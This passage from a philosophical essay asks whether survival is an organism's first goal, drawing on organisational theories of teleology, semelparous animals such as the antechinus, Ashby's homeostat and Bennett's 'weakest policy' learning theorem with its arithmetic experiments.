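Physiologists can confirm the first two claims, but no experiment could confirm the third, and the argument depends on it. Mossio and Bich support it by comparing organisms with artefacts. The people who make and use a knife give it its purpose, which is to cut, not to keep itself in existence. An organism has no maker or user to give it a purpose, but its existence depends on its own activity, so Mossio and Bich say that its goal and its existence "are one and the same thing".

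Mossio and Bich use the same comparison against the cybernetic version, whose definition of a goal does not distinguish a range that a designer chose from a range outside which the system would die. This difference is what matters on their account, and it provides a standard for judging when an organism is failing, as one might judge a thermostat faulty. A body that reliably settles into a state in which it cannot maintain itself is failing, however steady that state is.

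Their third claim is plausible if a goal is just an effect that helps to explain why the thing producing it exists. A heart is alive today partly because it beat yesterday. The philosopher Thomas Teufel has objected that a whole cannot literally be the cause and effect of itself, because its parts have changed by the time the effects arrive, making it a different whole. Cuciniello replies for the organisational side that the relevant whole is a set of relations between constraints, and that these relations can stay the same while material passes through the organism.

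But an effect may explain a thing's existence without being something the thing pursues. A description of closure specifies what maintains what but includes little about disturbances. A cell could have perfect closure and still fall apart at the first change in temperature, and would then fail Nagel's test of persistence. So closure can supply the standard of success, but something else has to make the organism tend towards it.

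García-Valdecasas makes a related complaint, that Mossio and his colleagues treat a conditional explanation ("without this, that would not happen") as a teleological one ("this happens for the sake of that"). He points out that hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but causing heart attacks is not their function. The example is weak, because heart attacks don't help keep hearts in existence, so Mossio and Bich would not count them as a function either. The complaint itself is harder to answer. An organism must do certain things or cease to exist, but this is a conditional fact, and the same kind of fact is true of a fire, which must have oxygen or go out.

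### The candle flame

A fire is the usual test case. Mossio and Bich quote the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who observed that a candle flame keeps itself burning in several ways. It stays hot enough for combustion, vaporises wax into fuel, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and removes waste gases.

Researchers disagree about whether the flame constrains itself. Bickhard thinks it contributes to its own persistence. Others hold that the candle and the surrounding air fully determine what happens, and that the flame's stable shape is a description of the result and has no causal effect. Mossio and Bich leave the dispute open, although they lean towards Bickhard, and they accept that if the flame does constrain itself, it has an intrinsic goal. The goal would be minimal, because the flame would produce only one constraint, its own overall structure, whereas a cell produces a network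 of constraints. The parts of the flame would have no functions.

Many people will take this as a reason to reject the account. García-Valdecasas denies that flames have goals because he thinks such processes tend to use up the differences in energy and material that drive them. A flame burns its wax as fast as conditions allow and then goes out. But bacteria in a sealed flask also multiply until they have exhausted their food, so running out of fuel does not distinguish flames from organisms.

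A better way to distinguish a flame from a cell is that a cell rebuilds its membrane, while a flame slowly destroys its wick, which is one of its constraints because it channels melted wax to the flame. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, use a similar criterion. They count a system as autonomous only if it regenerates the constraints that make it possible, and they exclude flames because a flame does not produce and repair what sustains it. This seems the right distinction, though it is not a sharp one. A flame does produce its air current, and no cell produces all of its constraints. A cell living in a pond, for example, did not make the pond.

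### Precariousness

Flames and cells, unlike boulders, are precarious, meaning that their processes would stop if the system ceased to sustain them. Beer and Di Paolo have analysed this idea. López-Díaz and Gershenson draw on their work to argue that precariousness introduces a standard, because once a self-maintaining system can break down, some events preserve it and others end it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson add that precariousness makes timing essential. Each constraint works only for a while, so other processes have to replace it before it fails. A cell's membrane, enzymes and ribosomes support one another, but they wear out at different speeds. If all the ribosomes failed before their replacements were ready, the cell would have no way to finish making them.

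Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) say in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that an organism has a minimum standard for its behaviour because it manufactures itself: "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". They say it can also set goals of its own beyond survival. They think motivation ultimately comes from fragility and mortality, and they argue that machines and algorithms have only the purposes people give them.

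This would answer García-Valdecasas if it were established, because an organism driven to go on living acts for the sake of something. But the danger of breaking down doesn't by itself produce a drive to avoid it. The flame is in constant danger of going out, and nobody thinks it is motivated to burn. Calling a bacterium "motivated" must therefore mean that it has something the flame lacks.

### The glider

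Randall Beer has explored these ideas using the glider, a pattern far simpler than a cell. The glider occurs in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

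A glider has five live squares within a three-by-three block: the middle of the top row, the right end of the middle row, and all of the bottom row. Four steps later, the same shape reappears one square down and one square to the right. After twelve steps, it covers none of the squares it started on. The glider is precarious because each live square would die at the next step if it were alone.

The rules are so simple that anyone with squared paper can list the disturbances that a glider survives. Suppose that one of its five live squares suddenly dies, with nothing else nearby:

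| Square that dies | What becomes of the pattern |
|---|---|
| Top | After three steps, a ring of six live squares that never changes |
| Middle row | Eventually, four short bars that flip back and forth for ever |
| Bottom left | After two steps, a block of four live squares that never changes |
| Bottom middle | Nothing is left after two steps |
| Bottom right | Nothing is left after three steps |

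The glider survives none of these losses. Extra live squares are sometimes harmless. A square that appears diagonally behind the glider, touching only the top left corner of the three-by-three block, dies at the next step and has no effect. A square that appears against the left side of the middle row destroys the glider, turning it into a well-known pattern that takes more than 1,100 steps to settle down and sends six new gliders across the grid.

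In three of the five cases in the table, something lasts for ever. Losing the bottom left square, for example, turns the glider into a block of four, which is as permanent as any glider and whose squares also keep one another alive. If lasting were all that counted, this loss would do no harm. It counts as the end of the glider only if the glider's particular organisation has to survive. An organisational theorist can likewise say that a mouse ends when it loses its organisation, even though most of its atoms are still there. But the theorist then has to explain why this group of squares should be judged by whether it remains a glider, when it could equally well become a block.

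The glider lacks much that matters in organisms. It needs no energy or materials, and it does not respond to a threat until the threat touches it.

### Better and worse

Di Paolo saw a similar gap in the theory of autopoiesis. A system that produces itself either keeps doing so or stops, so the theory distinguishes only between alive and dead. It gives no basis for calling a hungry animal worse off than a well-fed one. García-Valdecasas reports that Di Paolo's remedy is to require the organism to have some access to how close it is to death and where its present course would take it. Di Paolo calls the capacity to respond to this information *adaptivity*.

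The foraging animal that wanders and turns back when its spare energy reaches zero is regulating itself in Di Paolo's sense, because something in it must register how close it is to the limit of survival. Its states now differ by degree, and these differences affect its behaviour as well as being measurable by a biologist.

Organisational theorists describe this as a second layer of constraints that adjusts the first. Cuciniello's example is *E. coli*, which has proteins that switch the genes for digesting lactose on or off depending on which sugars are available. These proteins don't digest anything themselves. The rest of the cell produces them, but their activity depends on the food supply, and this partial independence lets them regulate the cell's metabolism.

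Adaptivity separates the bacterium from the flame much better than precariousness does. A flame shrinks as its wax runs low, but it has no mechanism that detects the shortage and makes it burn more efficiently. Adaptivity also gives some content to the claim that organisms are motivated. A bacterium that adjusts its swimming to its own energy supply, as *E. coli* does when it follows oxygen, has part of what "motivated" implies, whether or not it feels anything.

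### Whether anything benefits

García-Valdecasas thinks all these accounts miss what makes a process teleological, which is that it happens for the good of someone or something. He illustrates this with a set of three kinds of molecule in which A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The set regenerates itself and lacks only a membrane. But he sees no beneficiary in it, because the new molecules of A are different objects from the old ones and "the set" is an abstraction.

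The example is awkward for Mossio and Bich as well as for Maturana and Varela. Molecules that speed up reactions without being used up are constraints. Each of these three molecules depends on another and has another depending on it, so the set has closure by the definition. Mossio and Bich respond that they know of no clear case of such a network outside biology except in theoretical models. They think a real one would have to be so complex that it would be at the edge of life anyway, and they would then accept that it had a goal.

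López-Díaz and Gershenson offer an answer with fewer drawbacks, treating autonomy, goal-directedness and agency as separate conditions that a system may meet in different combinations. A set like A, B and C promotes its own growth but doesn't regulate or preserve itself. An autonomous system rebuilds its own constraints. It is also goal-directed if it tends to keep or regain the conditions it needs to stay viable, and it is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on what may happen next. By these definitions, a simple cell could have survival as its goal without being an agent. A thermostat would not count as goal-directed, because people chose its target and it does not make its own sensor.

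García-Valdecasas prefers the *autogen*, a model by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon that adds a shell to the self-renewing set. One by-product of the set's reactions is a molecule that assembles itself into the shell, much as the coat of a virus does, and the shell tends to form where the reactions are fastest. Once closed, it cuts off their supply of material, so they stop before using everything up. If something breaks the shell open where fresh material is available, the reactions start again and build a new one. García-Valdecasas argues that the reactions and the shell's assembly limit each other, and that together they form an individual whose integrity their work preserves.

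The autogen is an elegant way to stop a runaway reaction, but it is hard to see how it does better on his own test. The shell re-forms because of the way the molecules interact, and a string of conditionals could describe this just as well without mentioning a beneficiary. If the autogen has a good of its own, a cell with closure and regulation surely has one too. The disagreement is then about whether continuing to exist can be good for a thing that feels nothing (see "Whether staying alive is good for the organism, and whether it is felt").

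### Where the regulators get their goals

Cuciniello is more sympathetic to the organisational approach and asks what sort of purpose it explains. She distinguishes two versions. In the *minimal* version, an organism maintains one stable organisation. After a person loses a kidney, for example, the other grows and takes over its work, so the body keeps doing what it did before. She thinks this version gives purpose a natural basis, but only because its view of purpose is so narrow. It is a theory of physiology, in which the goal is to keep everything important the same.

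Organisms also change drastically, as when a tadpole's body dismantles its gills and tail. A tadpole that aimed to preserve its present organisation would keep them. The *regulative* version allows for this by treating regulation as a source of change as well as stability. Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings, who apply it to development, argue that the tadpole maintains itself at each stage and that regulation takes it from one self-maintaining organisation to the next. They deny that it aims to become a frog. Critics of the approach reply that what a tadpole needs to live as a tadpole does not explain why it becomes anything else.

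Cuciniello notices that organisational theorists describe the goal ambiguously, sometimes as the organism's existence and sometimes as the particular conditions of its existence. If the goal is to go on existing in some form, turning into a frog and remaining a tadpole are both compatible with it, and it doesn't favour either. As in the foraging example, the need to survive limits what the organism can do, but something else determines what it does within those limits.

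The main difficulty Cuciniello raises concerns the regulators themselves. They can adjust the rest of the organism because their activity is partly independent of it. But then the rest of the organism doesn't fully determine what they should do, and it is unclear what makes one setting right and another wrong. Some organisational theorists answer that the regulators have evolved. Cuciniello points out that regulation then sets the organism's goals "on behalf of" natural selection, so a theory meant to explain goals by present organisation ends up explaining them by evolutionary history.

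She tentatively suggests that theorists should extend the idea of self-maintenance to the whole lineage, since organisms influence their own evolution through what they do. López-Díaz and Gershenson also give history a role, saying that what an organism senses and controls, and what counts as viable for it, become stable over time and can sometimes be revised. On their account, these things are the organism's own because it builds and maintains the apparatus it uses for sensing and control.

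A simpler reply is that the swamp bacterium's regulators would have the same settings as those of any other *E. coli*, and if these settings are right, they are right because they keep the bacterium alive now.

This reply keeps the goal in the present, but if keeping the organism alive is the only standard, every regulator that endangers the organism is defective. Busseniers and colleagues warn that systems sometimes have goals that are independent of their survival or even work against it. Some hormones, for example, drive an animal to risk its life in order to breed. No biologist would call these hormones a malfunction, as the survival standard requires.

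## Whether the first goal is survival or reproduction

The hormones of a male antechinus, a mouse-like Australian marsupial, kill him. He mates during a single short season when he is about 11 months old, and within two or three weeks every male in the population is dead. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) reports that only castrated males survive.

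If staying alive is every organism's first goal, natural selection has produced an animal that always fails to achieve that goal. This can happen because selection favours fitness, and maximising fitness sometimes involves dying early.

### Counting offspring

A simple measure of fitness is the number of offspring an organism can expect in its lifetime:

R = l₁m₁ + l₂m₂ + l₃m₃ + …

Here lₓ is the probability of surviving to age x, and mₓ is the average number of offspring at that age.

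Suppose type A survives each year with probability 0.9 and has one offspring in every year it completes. On average, it completes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 years and so has 9 offspring. Type B has the same chance of completing its first year, but then bears 12 offspring and dies. On average, it has 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 offspring and completes 0.9 years. Measured by expected offspring, B is fitter, although it completes a tenth as many years on average.

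The sum doesn't account for when the births happen. In a growing population, early births contribute more to growth because those offspring start breeding sooner. If the young survive and breed as their parents did, each breeding A leaves 1.8 breeders a year later on average (0.9 for itself and 0.9 for its offspring), while each breeding B leaves 10.8. Timing therefore increases B's lead, and B could match A's growth with only two offspring.

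The ecologist Lamont Cole made the first mathematical model comparing organisms that breed once with those that breed repeatedly. He found that a very small increase in the number of young was enough to make up for dying after breeding once. This result became known as Cole's paradox, because it suggests that most organisms should breed once and die. Yet Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez count only about 5,000 animal species that do so, roughly 0.5 per cent of named animal species.

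Eric Charnov and William Schaffer resolved the paradox by giving young and adults different death rates. Suppose adults still survive each year with probability 0.9, but only one in ten of the young survives its first year. Each breeding A now leaves 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 breeder a year later, and a type that breeds once needs ten young to match it, not two. Selection favors dying after breeding only if the adult had little chance of breeding again or if its death allows it to produce many more young. An adult's survival counts in this calculation only through the offspring it may still have.

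### Animals that breed once and die

Pacific salmon fit this explanation well. They swim from the sea to the upper reaches of rivers to spawn, and few would survive to make the journey twice. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, members of the salmon family that breed once use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves to breed, while those that breed repeatedly use less than 60 per cent. They also report that Crespi and Teo compared 12 sea-going species with seven freshwater populations. The freshwater fish, which migrate only short distances, bred repeatedly and had smaller eggs.

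The salmon die a week or two after spawning, but not simply because they are old. Gems, Kern and colleagues (2021) report in *Reproductive Suicide* that blocking sexual maturation can prevent deaths of this kind and lengthen life dramatically. Removing the cells that produce eggs and sperm greatly extends the life of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which they argue dies in a similar way. Such interventions lengthen life only a little in animals that breed repeatedly. These experiments show that sexual maturity brings on the early death, but they don't show how many days a given amount of breeding takes off an animal's life, because blocking maturation also prevents many hormonal changes at once.

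Danger in the surroundings cannot explain why only male antechinuses die so young, because females share nests and home ranges with them yet can live for two years and breed twice. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez attribute the males' early deaths to competition to father offspring. Males mate for 12 to 14 hours at a time, which keeps rivals away, and the dominant males both father the most young and die soonest. Stress hormones sustain males by breaking down their tissues, but also disable their immune systems. *Response of the Agile Antechinus to Habitat Edge, Configuration and Condition* adds that males eventually cannot get enough food to maintain themselves.

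This is a problem for the organisational version of the argument, which says that an organism's goal is to maintain the conditions of its own existence. The male's body destroys those conditions while his hormones are working normally. A defender could say, probably correctly, that his death is only a side effect and that he never aims at it. But survival still loses its priority if his body sacrifices his life for something else.

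The young in a Japanese hump earwig's first brood eat their mother, and they survive poorly if they can't.

### When breeding costs little

Breeding is much less dangerous for most animals. To measure the danger in birds, researchers have often added eggs or chicks to a nest and checked whether the parents survived to the next year. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combined 58 estimates from such experiments with 20 from birds whose clutches varied naturally.

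Parents survived less well when experimenters enlarged their broods, but birds that naturally laid more eggs survived better. Winder and colleagues think that some birds are in better condition, or have better territories, and can both raise a large family and live a long time. Observational studies can therefore miss the harm that breeding does to survival.

The estimate implies that one extra egg would reduce a parent bird's chance of surviving the year only slightly, for example from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent, and the data were also compatible with no effect. The reduction was clearer when Winder and colleagues measured the increase in clutch size relative to the species' usual clutch. Their projections suggested that it would affect fitness substantially only if birds had to raise more young than their species normally does.

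In most birds, we can't easily tell whether survival or reproduction has priority, because the two rarely require different behaviour. This may be why biologists can so often speak of "survival and reproduction" as one goal without problems. Even when a parent delays breeding, the delay doesn't show which goal has priority. One Antarctic sea star broods its young for months, using up its energy stores, and then takes two years to recover before it breeds again. It might be preserving its life for its own sake or for the sake of later broods. Animals that breed once and die are rare, but we can learn more about this question from them because the two goals require different behaviour in them.

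### Workers that never breed

In many termite species, workers never breed, so R is zero for them however long they live. Biologists explain such workers with *inclusive fitness*, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction and its effect on its relatives' reproduction, giving more weight to closer relatives.

In animals with two parents, an individual's relatedness to a full brother or sister is one half on average, the same as to its own offspring. Suppose a termite worker gives up having two offspring, worth 2 × ½ = 1, and by doing so lets its parents raise five more, worth 5 × ½ = 2.5. Genes that lead to such behaviour can spread even though the worker has no descendants.

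Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but other workers usually eat them. Okasha notes that biologists explain this as though the bees wanted the queen's offspring reared instead. A queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker is related to the queen's sons by a quarter, but to a half-sister's sons by only an eighth. The same worker may also defend the hive by stinging a mammal, which usually kills her. Inclusive fitness explains both behaviours, but neither her own survival nor her own reproduction does.

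An organisational theorist could reply that it is the colony that maintains itself, and that a worker dies for it much as a skin cell dies for the body. This is a reasonable way to think about a hive, but a worker bee is also an organism, and according to step 4 of the argument, every organism's first goal is its own survival.

### Three meanings of "first"

Calling survival the "first" goal could mean that it came earliest, that other goals depend on it, or that it takes priority when goals conflict. The arguments for survival mostly support the first two meanings, but the antechinus is evidence against the third.

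If Heylighen is right that the first cells were already producing their own parts when selection began to refine them, then self-maintenance came first in time. But this does not give it priority over later goals. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly, but that does not mean a swallow's wing feathers are for warmth. Self-maintenance also comes first in an individual's life, but that does not give it priority either. A salmon feeds and grows for years, then makes a spawning journey that kills it.

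The claim that an organism must be alive to breed supports the second meaning and explains why selection so often favours traits that keep animals alive. But a precondition need not be the aim. Someone driving to the coast needs fuel, but having fuel is not the purpose of the trip, and they may be happy to arrive with the tank nearly empty. Survival is also a precondition only while the organism still has breeding to do or relatives to help.

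For the third meaning, fitness looks like a better candidate. Okasha cites Stuart West and Andy Gardner, who call inclusive fitness the "objective" of social behaviour, and Alan Grafen, who describes an organism's body and behaviour as an "instrument" for maximising a quantity. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) ties goals to reproduction more directly. Farnsworth points out that a star sustains itself by negative feedback but cannot inherit anything from a parent star. In his view, an organism's goal consists of inherited information, which selection continually optimises for reproductive success.

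Farnsworth also mentions a difference between stars and organisms that doesn't depend on breeding. A balance between pressure and gravity maintains a star, whereas an organism regulates itself around a value stored within it. Mules are almost always sterile, but they regulate their temperature as well as horses do. A mule has this mechanism because its ancestors bred successfully, but the mechanism controls its temperature whether or not the mule can breed.

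The male antechinus's death is part of a strategy that usually increases fitness, but a male who has failed to mate dies on the same schedule as one who has fathered many young. His body responds to rising testosterone, regardless of how many offspring he has. He can therefore follow a sign of reproductive opportunity without pursuing fitness itself, much as Adler's bacteria can follow a sign of food without pursuing survival itself.

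Okasha explains that when an evolutionary biologist says what an animal is trying to achieve, "goal" refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function, not its immediate cause. A honeybee, he writes, "does not really want anything" when she eats an egg. So fitness overrides survival when we explain why animals have the drives they have, but it doesn't follow that any animal has fitness as an aim, let alone an overriding one.

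Heylighen tries to avoid the choice by treating survival, growth and reproduction as aspects of one process, self-production, which an organism both maintains and expands. This works well for a bacterium that grows and divides in two. It is less convincing for the male antechinus, because he dies after mating and only his offspring's self-production continues. His behaviour makes sense if the goal is to keep the process going in either him or his offspring, but then the goal is no longer his own survival.

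Busseniers and colleagues doubt that there is always one overall goal. They say that the implicit goal of a system produced by evolution is survival and reproduction, while that of a self-producing system is self-maintenance. An organism is both kinds of system, so its goals can conflict. They add that survival can be measured in different ways. The male antechinus is again an example, because he may survive very well over his first 11 months but is certain to die before two years.

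Hunger, fear and the urge to mate can each direct an animal's behaviour, and the one that prevails varies with the animal's condition and the season. This seems the most accurate description of what goes on inside an animal, but we still need selection for fitness to explain why these drives have the strengths they do. Busseniers and colleagues also expect an organism's goals to become coherent, so that they support one another.

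### Unity of purpose

Okasha makes a similar kind of coherence, which he calls *unity of purpose*, a condition for treating an organism as an agent with a goal. An organism has unity of purpose if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal. Okasha needs this condition because functions belong to traits, whereas goals belong to whole organisms. We can say what a stag's antlers are for without considering the rest of the stag, but to say what the stag is trying to achieve, we have to assume that his traits broadly work together.

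Okasha compares this with how we understand people. We can make sense of someone with a few conflicting aims, but if the conflicts are too many or too severe, we can no longer say what the person is trying to do.

Genes within one organism can conflict. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy the sperm carrying a Y. These males have far fewer working sperm, but as long as enough remain to fertilise the eggs, that X chromosome reaches all of a male's offspring instead of half. This trait helps a single chromosome at the male's expense, unlike most of his traits, which help him reproduce.

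Okasha also imagines a mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pups that don't carry a copy of it. Suppose four of her eight pups carry the gene. If she rears all eight and 40 per cent survive, she has on average 3.2 surviving offspring, 1.6 of them with the gene. If she kills the four without it and the extra milk raises the survival of the rest to 60 per cent, she has on average 2.4 surviving offspring, all with the gene. The killing therefore leaves more copies of the gene in surviving pups, even though the mother has fewer surviving offspring. Selection could explain her behaviour, but we could not explain it as an attempt to leave surviving offspring.

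Such conflicts exist in many species, but organisms have mechanisms that limit them. For example, each of an animal's two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of ending up in any given egg or sperm. Okasha thinks these mechanisms work well enough that treating organisms as agents usually captures a real pattern, even if the language of wanting and trying is mostly metaphorical.

When an organism has this unity, its traits are unified around fitness, not survival. Okasha's example of an ant infected with the lancet liver fluke, a parasitic worm, shows why the difference matters. Every evening the ant climbs to the tip of a blade of grass and clamps itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep more likely to swallow it, and the fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant and the male antechinus both behave in ways that tend to kill them, so both are malfunctioning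 in the same way if survival is the standard. But only the ant is malfunctioning if the standard is fitness, because its climb helps the parasite to reproduce, while the antechinus's fatal mating season helps him to reproduce.

Survival does have one advantage over fitness as the first goal. The fly's sperm-killing X chromosome and his other chromosomes benefit from the success of different sperm, but none of them will reach the next generation unless he lives long enough to mate. They all benefit when he finds food and escapes predators. Staying alive can therefore be a common purpose even in an organism whose genes conflict over reproduction, though only while it still has a chance to mate.

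## How an organism can learn what keeps it alive

Natural selection can change how sea turtles respond to light, but too slowly to help one that hatches beside a brightly lit hotel. An animal in conditions its ancestors never met has to learn for itself which behaviour it can survive. It can't do this by trying everything, because it can't learn from an action that kills it.

In Ashby's solution, a warning makes the animal change its behaviour before it dies. Bennett looks instead at what an animal could infer from everything it has done and survived.

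### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat in the 1940s to demonstrate his idea. Strix Research, a website that retells his book *Design for a Brain*, gives many of the details. The machine works like this:

1. Each of its four units has a magnet with a needle attached. Currents from the other three units, and from the unit itself, push the needle to one side or the other, so every unit affects every other.
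2. The settings of each unit determine how strongly these currents act and in which direction. With some settings, the needles return to the centre after a push. With others, they run off to one side.
3. If a needle moves past a critical point, a switch in its unit steps to the next of 25 positions, which gives the unit new settings. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers, so nothing about the new settings makes them likely to work.
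4. If the needles still run off, the switches step again. Once all the needles stay near the centre, the switches stop and the machine keeps its current settings.

Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 possible settings.

Ashby called a system of this kind *ultrastable*. A marble in a bowl is merely stable, because it cannot recover if someone turns the bowl upside down. The homeostat can recover from a comparable change without anyone having prepared it for that particular change. If an operator reverses a connection, so that a current that used to push a needle back now pushes it away, the switches step until they reach settings that work with the reversed connection.

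According to Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, Ashby came to see ultrastability as necessary for adaptation in living things, not just a plausible explanation for it.

The homeostat survives its failures because it isn't damaged when a needle reaches the end of its scale. An animal, however, needs a warning while it can still save itself. Suppose the foraging animal is two steps from food with four units of energy, but doesn't know which way the food is. It walks in one direction and turns round if its energy falls to a certain level before it has eaten. If it sets off the wrong way and turns at three units, it is three steps from the food and can just reach it. If it turns at two units, it is four steps away and will starve. The warning therefore has to come at the edge of the viability kernel, well before the energy runs out.

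The homeostat also shows one way that a limit that only rules things out can lead to definite behaviour. It abandons settings that fail to keep it within the limit and stops at the first that work. Which settings those are depends on the random numbers and the starting position, so two homeostats in the same surroundings may settle into different behaviour, and neither will go on to try for better settings.

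### Why the search needs separate parts

Random search works for four units but soon takes too long as the number of variables grows. Suppose new settings have an even chance of keeping each variable within its range, and that if any variable goes out of range, all the settings must be chosen again. Four variables need 2⁴ = 16 tries on average, and 20 need about a million. A hundred need about 10³⁰, which at one try per second would take far longer than the universe has existed.

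The task is easy if the variables are independent and each keeps its settings once they work. A system that dealt with a hundred variables one after another would need about 200 tries in total. If it dealt with all of them at once, about eight rounds would usually be enough.

In the homeostat, every unit affects the others, so a change that settles one needle can send another off its scale. An animal's systems are only partly connected. A mammal can adjust its breathing without relearning how to digest food, but it can't regulate its temperature and water entirely separately, because sweating to cool down uses up water. An animal that searches as Ashby described therefore has to inherit or develop a body in which most problems are nearly separate.

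Even then, the homeostat's only record of the past is its current settings. If the operator reverses a connection and later restores it, the machine may have to search again. An animal that remembers what worked could do much better.

### Learning from a history of survival

Bennett and his colleagues treat the examples of fit behaviour in an organism's history as a *child* task, and all of its fit behaviour as the *parent* task. The parent includes all the situations and correct outputs in the child, plus new situations. In their theory, an organism learns when it chooses a policy that is correct for the child and turns out to be correct for the parent too.

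The difficulty is that many policies agree with the same history. Suppose the foraging animal has been in one dangerous situation, three steps from food with three units of energy, and survived by moving toward the food. Suppose it also knows that waiting or walking away would have been fatal. Four policies then fit its history:

| Policy | Complete turns it allows | Correct whenever the animal has no energy to spare? |
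|---|---|---|
| Moves toward the food | 20 | Yes |
| Has three units and moves toward the food | 5 | No |
| Is three steps away and moves toward the food | 4 | No |
| Is three steps away, has three units and moves toward the food | 1 | No |

A policy in this notation is a description that the animal's behaviour must match, not an "if … then" rule. When the animal is two steps from the food with two units, the last three policies allow no action, because none could make their descriptions true. The first policy requires it to move toward the food, which saves it.

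The *weakness* of a policy is the number of its completions, which are the statements in the body's language that are compatible with it. The table counts only statements that describe a complete turn, but the first policy is also the weakest if we count incomplete ones. Bennett's rule, "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary," means choosing the weakest policy that fits the history.

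This rule differs from the familiar advice to choose the simplest explanation. "All things are blue crabs" is a short statement, but it rules out nearly everything. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, gives a formal example of two policies that fit the same task. One is a single program compatible with two statements, and the other is a pair of programs compatible with four. A learner that prefers short policies chooses the first, but one that follows Bennett's rule chooses the second.

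Simple rules often hold up well in new situations. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett explains this as a side effect of the limited vocabulary a body can express. With a limited vocabulary, it is efficient to give the most widely useful policies the shortest forms, much as common words tend to be short. Simplicity is then correlated with success, but on his account weakness causes the success.

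### The theorem

Bennett argues that the weakest policy has the best chance of carrying over if all tasks are equally likely. Let U be the set of unseen statements, meaning those that could not be outputs in any situation the organism has met. If E_π is the set of statements compatible with a policy π, the probability that π also holds for the unknown parent task is

P = 2^|E_π ∩ U| / 2^|U|.

The vertical bars mean "the number of statements in". With four unseen statements, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of correct ones, from none to all four. A policy that covers three statements covers 2³ = 8 combinations, so P is 8/16, or 1/2. A policy that covers one statement covers two combinations (that statement or nothing), so P is 2/16, or 1/8.

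The formula therefore always gives the weaker policy a higher probability, and it gives a probability of 1 to a policy that covers all the unseen statements. Bennett notes that the best policy for a learner with no information is the empty one, which rules nothing out.

### Whether the proof counts fatal mistakes

An animal that rules nothing out may not live long. To see how the formula deals with this, suppose an animal comes across four unfamiliar kinds of berry, and let the four unseen statements be that it eats each kind. Any combination of the four may be safe, with all 16 equally likely. One policy allows the animal to eat three of the kinds, and another allows it to eat only one. The chance that a policy succeeds depends on what we require of it:

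| Requirement | Policy allowing three kinds | Policy allowing one kind |
|---|---|---|
| It allows every safe kind | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| It allows only safe kinds | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| It allows exactly the safe kinds | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Bennett's formula, which penalizes a policy for forbidding a safe berry but not for permitting a deadly one, gives the first row. If we instead require that the policy never permit a deadly berry, the result reverses under the same assumptions, and the stronger policy does better. Bennett's definition of a correct policy matches the third row, where weakness makes no difference.

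The first row comes from how the proof counts tasks. In one version of *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett credits Nora Belrose with noticing that he had miscounted them, calls the error significant, and adds several steps to correct it. The revised proof treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, even if the situations differ. It therefore counts a place where only the safe berries grow as equivalent to one where the deadly kinds grow too. Permitting the deadly kinds is harmless where only safe berries grow, because the animal never finds any deadly ones, but it could kill the animal where both grow.

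Bennett's proof that weakness is necessary has the same gap. Bennett correctly argues that a policy can't be right if it allows fewer outputs than there are correct ones, but a policy that allows too many is also wrong.

How cautious an animal should be depends on how hungry it is and how common poison is, and the formula includes neither. A defender could point out that an animal that refuses every new food may starve, which is a good reason not to prefer the strongest policy either.

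### The experiments

Bennett tested the rule on binary arithmetic, using eight-bit strings in which the first four bits were the input and the last four the answer. Addition and multiplication each had 16 such strings. The program deleted the bit in one position from every string, and the task was to restore it. In each trial, the program received some of the complete strings and found both the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them. A policy succeeded only if it reproduced all 16 strings and allowed no wrong ones.

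| Operation | Examples seen | Success of weakest policy | Success of shortest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett's later paper *Is Complexity an Illusion?* overstates these results. The original paper reports that the weakest policy's success rate was 110–500 per cent of the shortest policy's, or 1.1 to 5 times as high. The later paper calls this a "110 – 500% improvement", but the improvement was 10 to 400 per cent. The largest ratio comes from two very low rates, 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and the difference behind the smallest, 11 against 10, is well within the margin of error.

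The advantage is much clearer with more examples, although the comparison is not very demanding. When 14 of the 16 addition strings are known, only two bits remain to be found. Tossing a coin for each would get both right 25 per cent of the time, and the shortest policy got both right 24 per cent of the time.

The experiments counted only exact matches as successes, so they penalised policies for permitting wrong answers, which the formula does not do. They are good evidence that weak policies can work well in these two tasks. But arithmetic is highly regular, so they don't confirm a theorem about a world in which every task is equally likely. Also, none of the program's mistakes ended its chance to learn.

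The March 2026 version of *Why Is Anything Conscious?* adds a benchmark that measures *regret*, or how far a choice falls short of the best available one. Under what Bennett and colleagues call an ignorance prior, choosing the weakest policy had zero regret, while choosing the shortest description had about 13.4 bits. If the ignorance prior gives every task the same weight, zero regret for the weakest policy follows from the theorem. The benchmark would then show that the calculation works as intended, but not that animals live in a world where every task has the same weight.

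Bennett published the code for the arithmetic experiments, but no independent group appears to have replicated them. Belrose's correction seems to be the only outside criticism that changed the proof.

### Whether all tasks are equally likely

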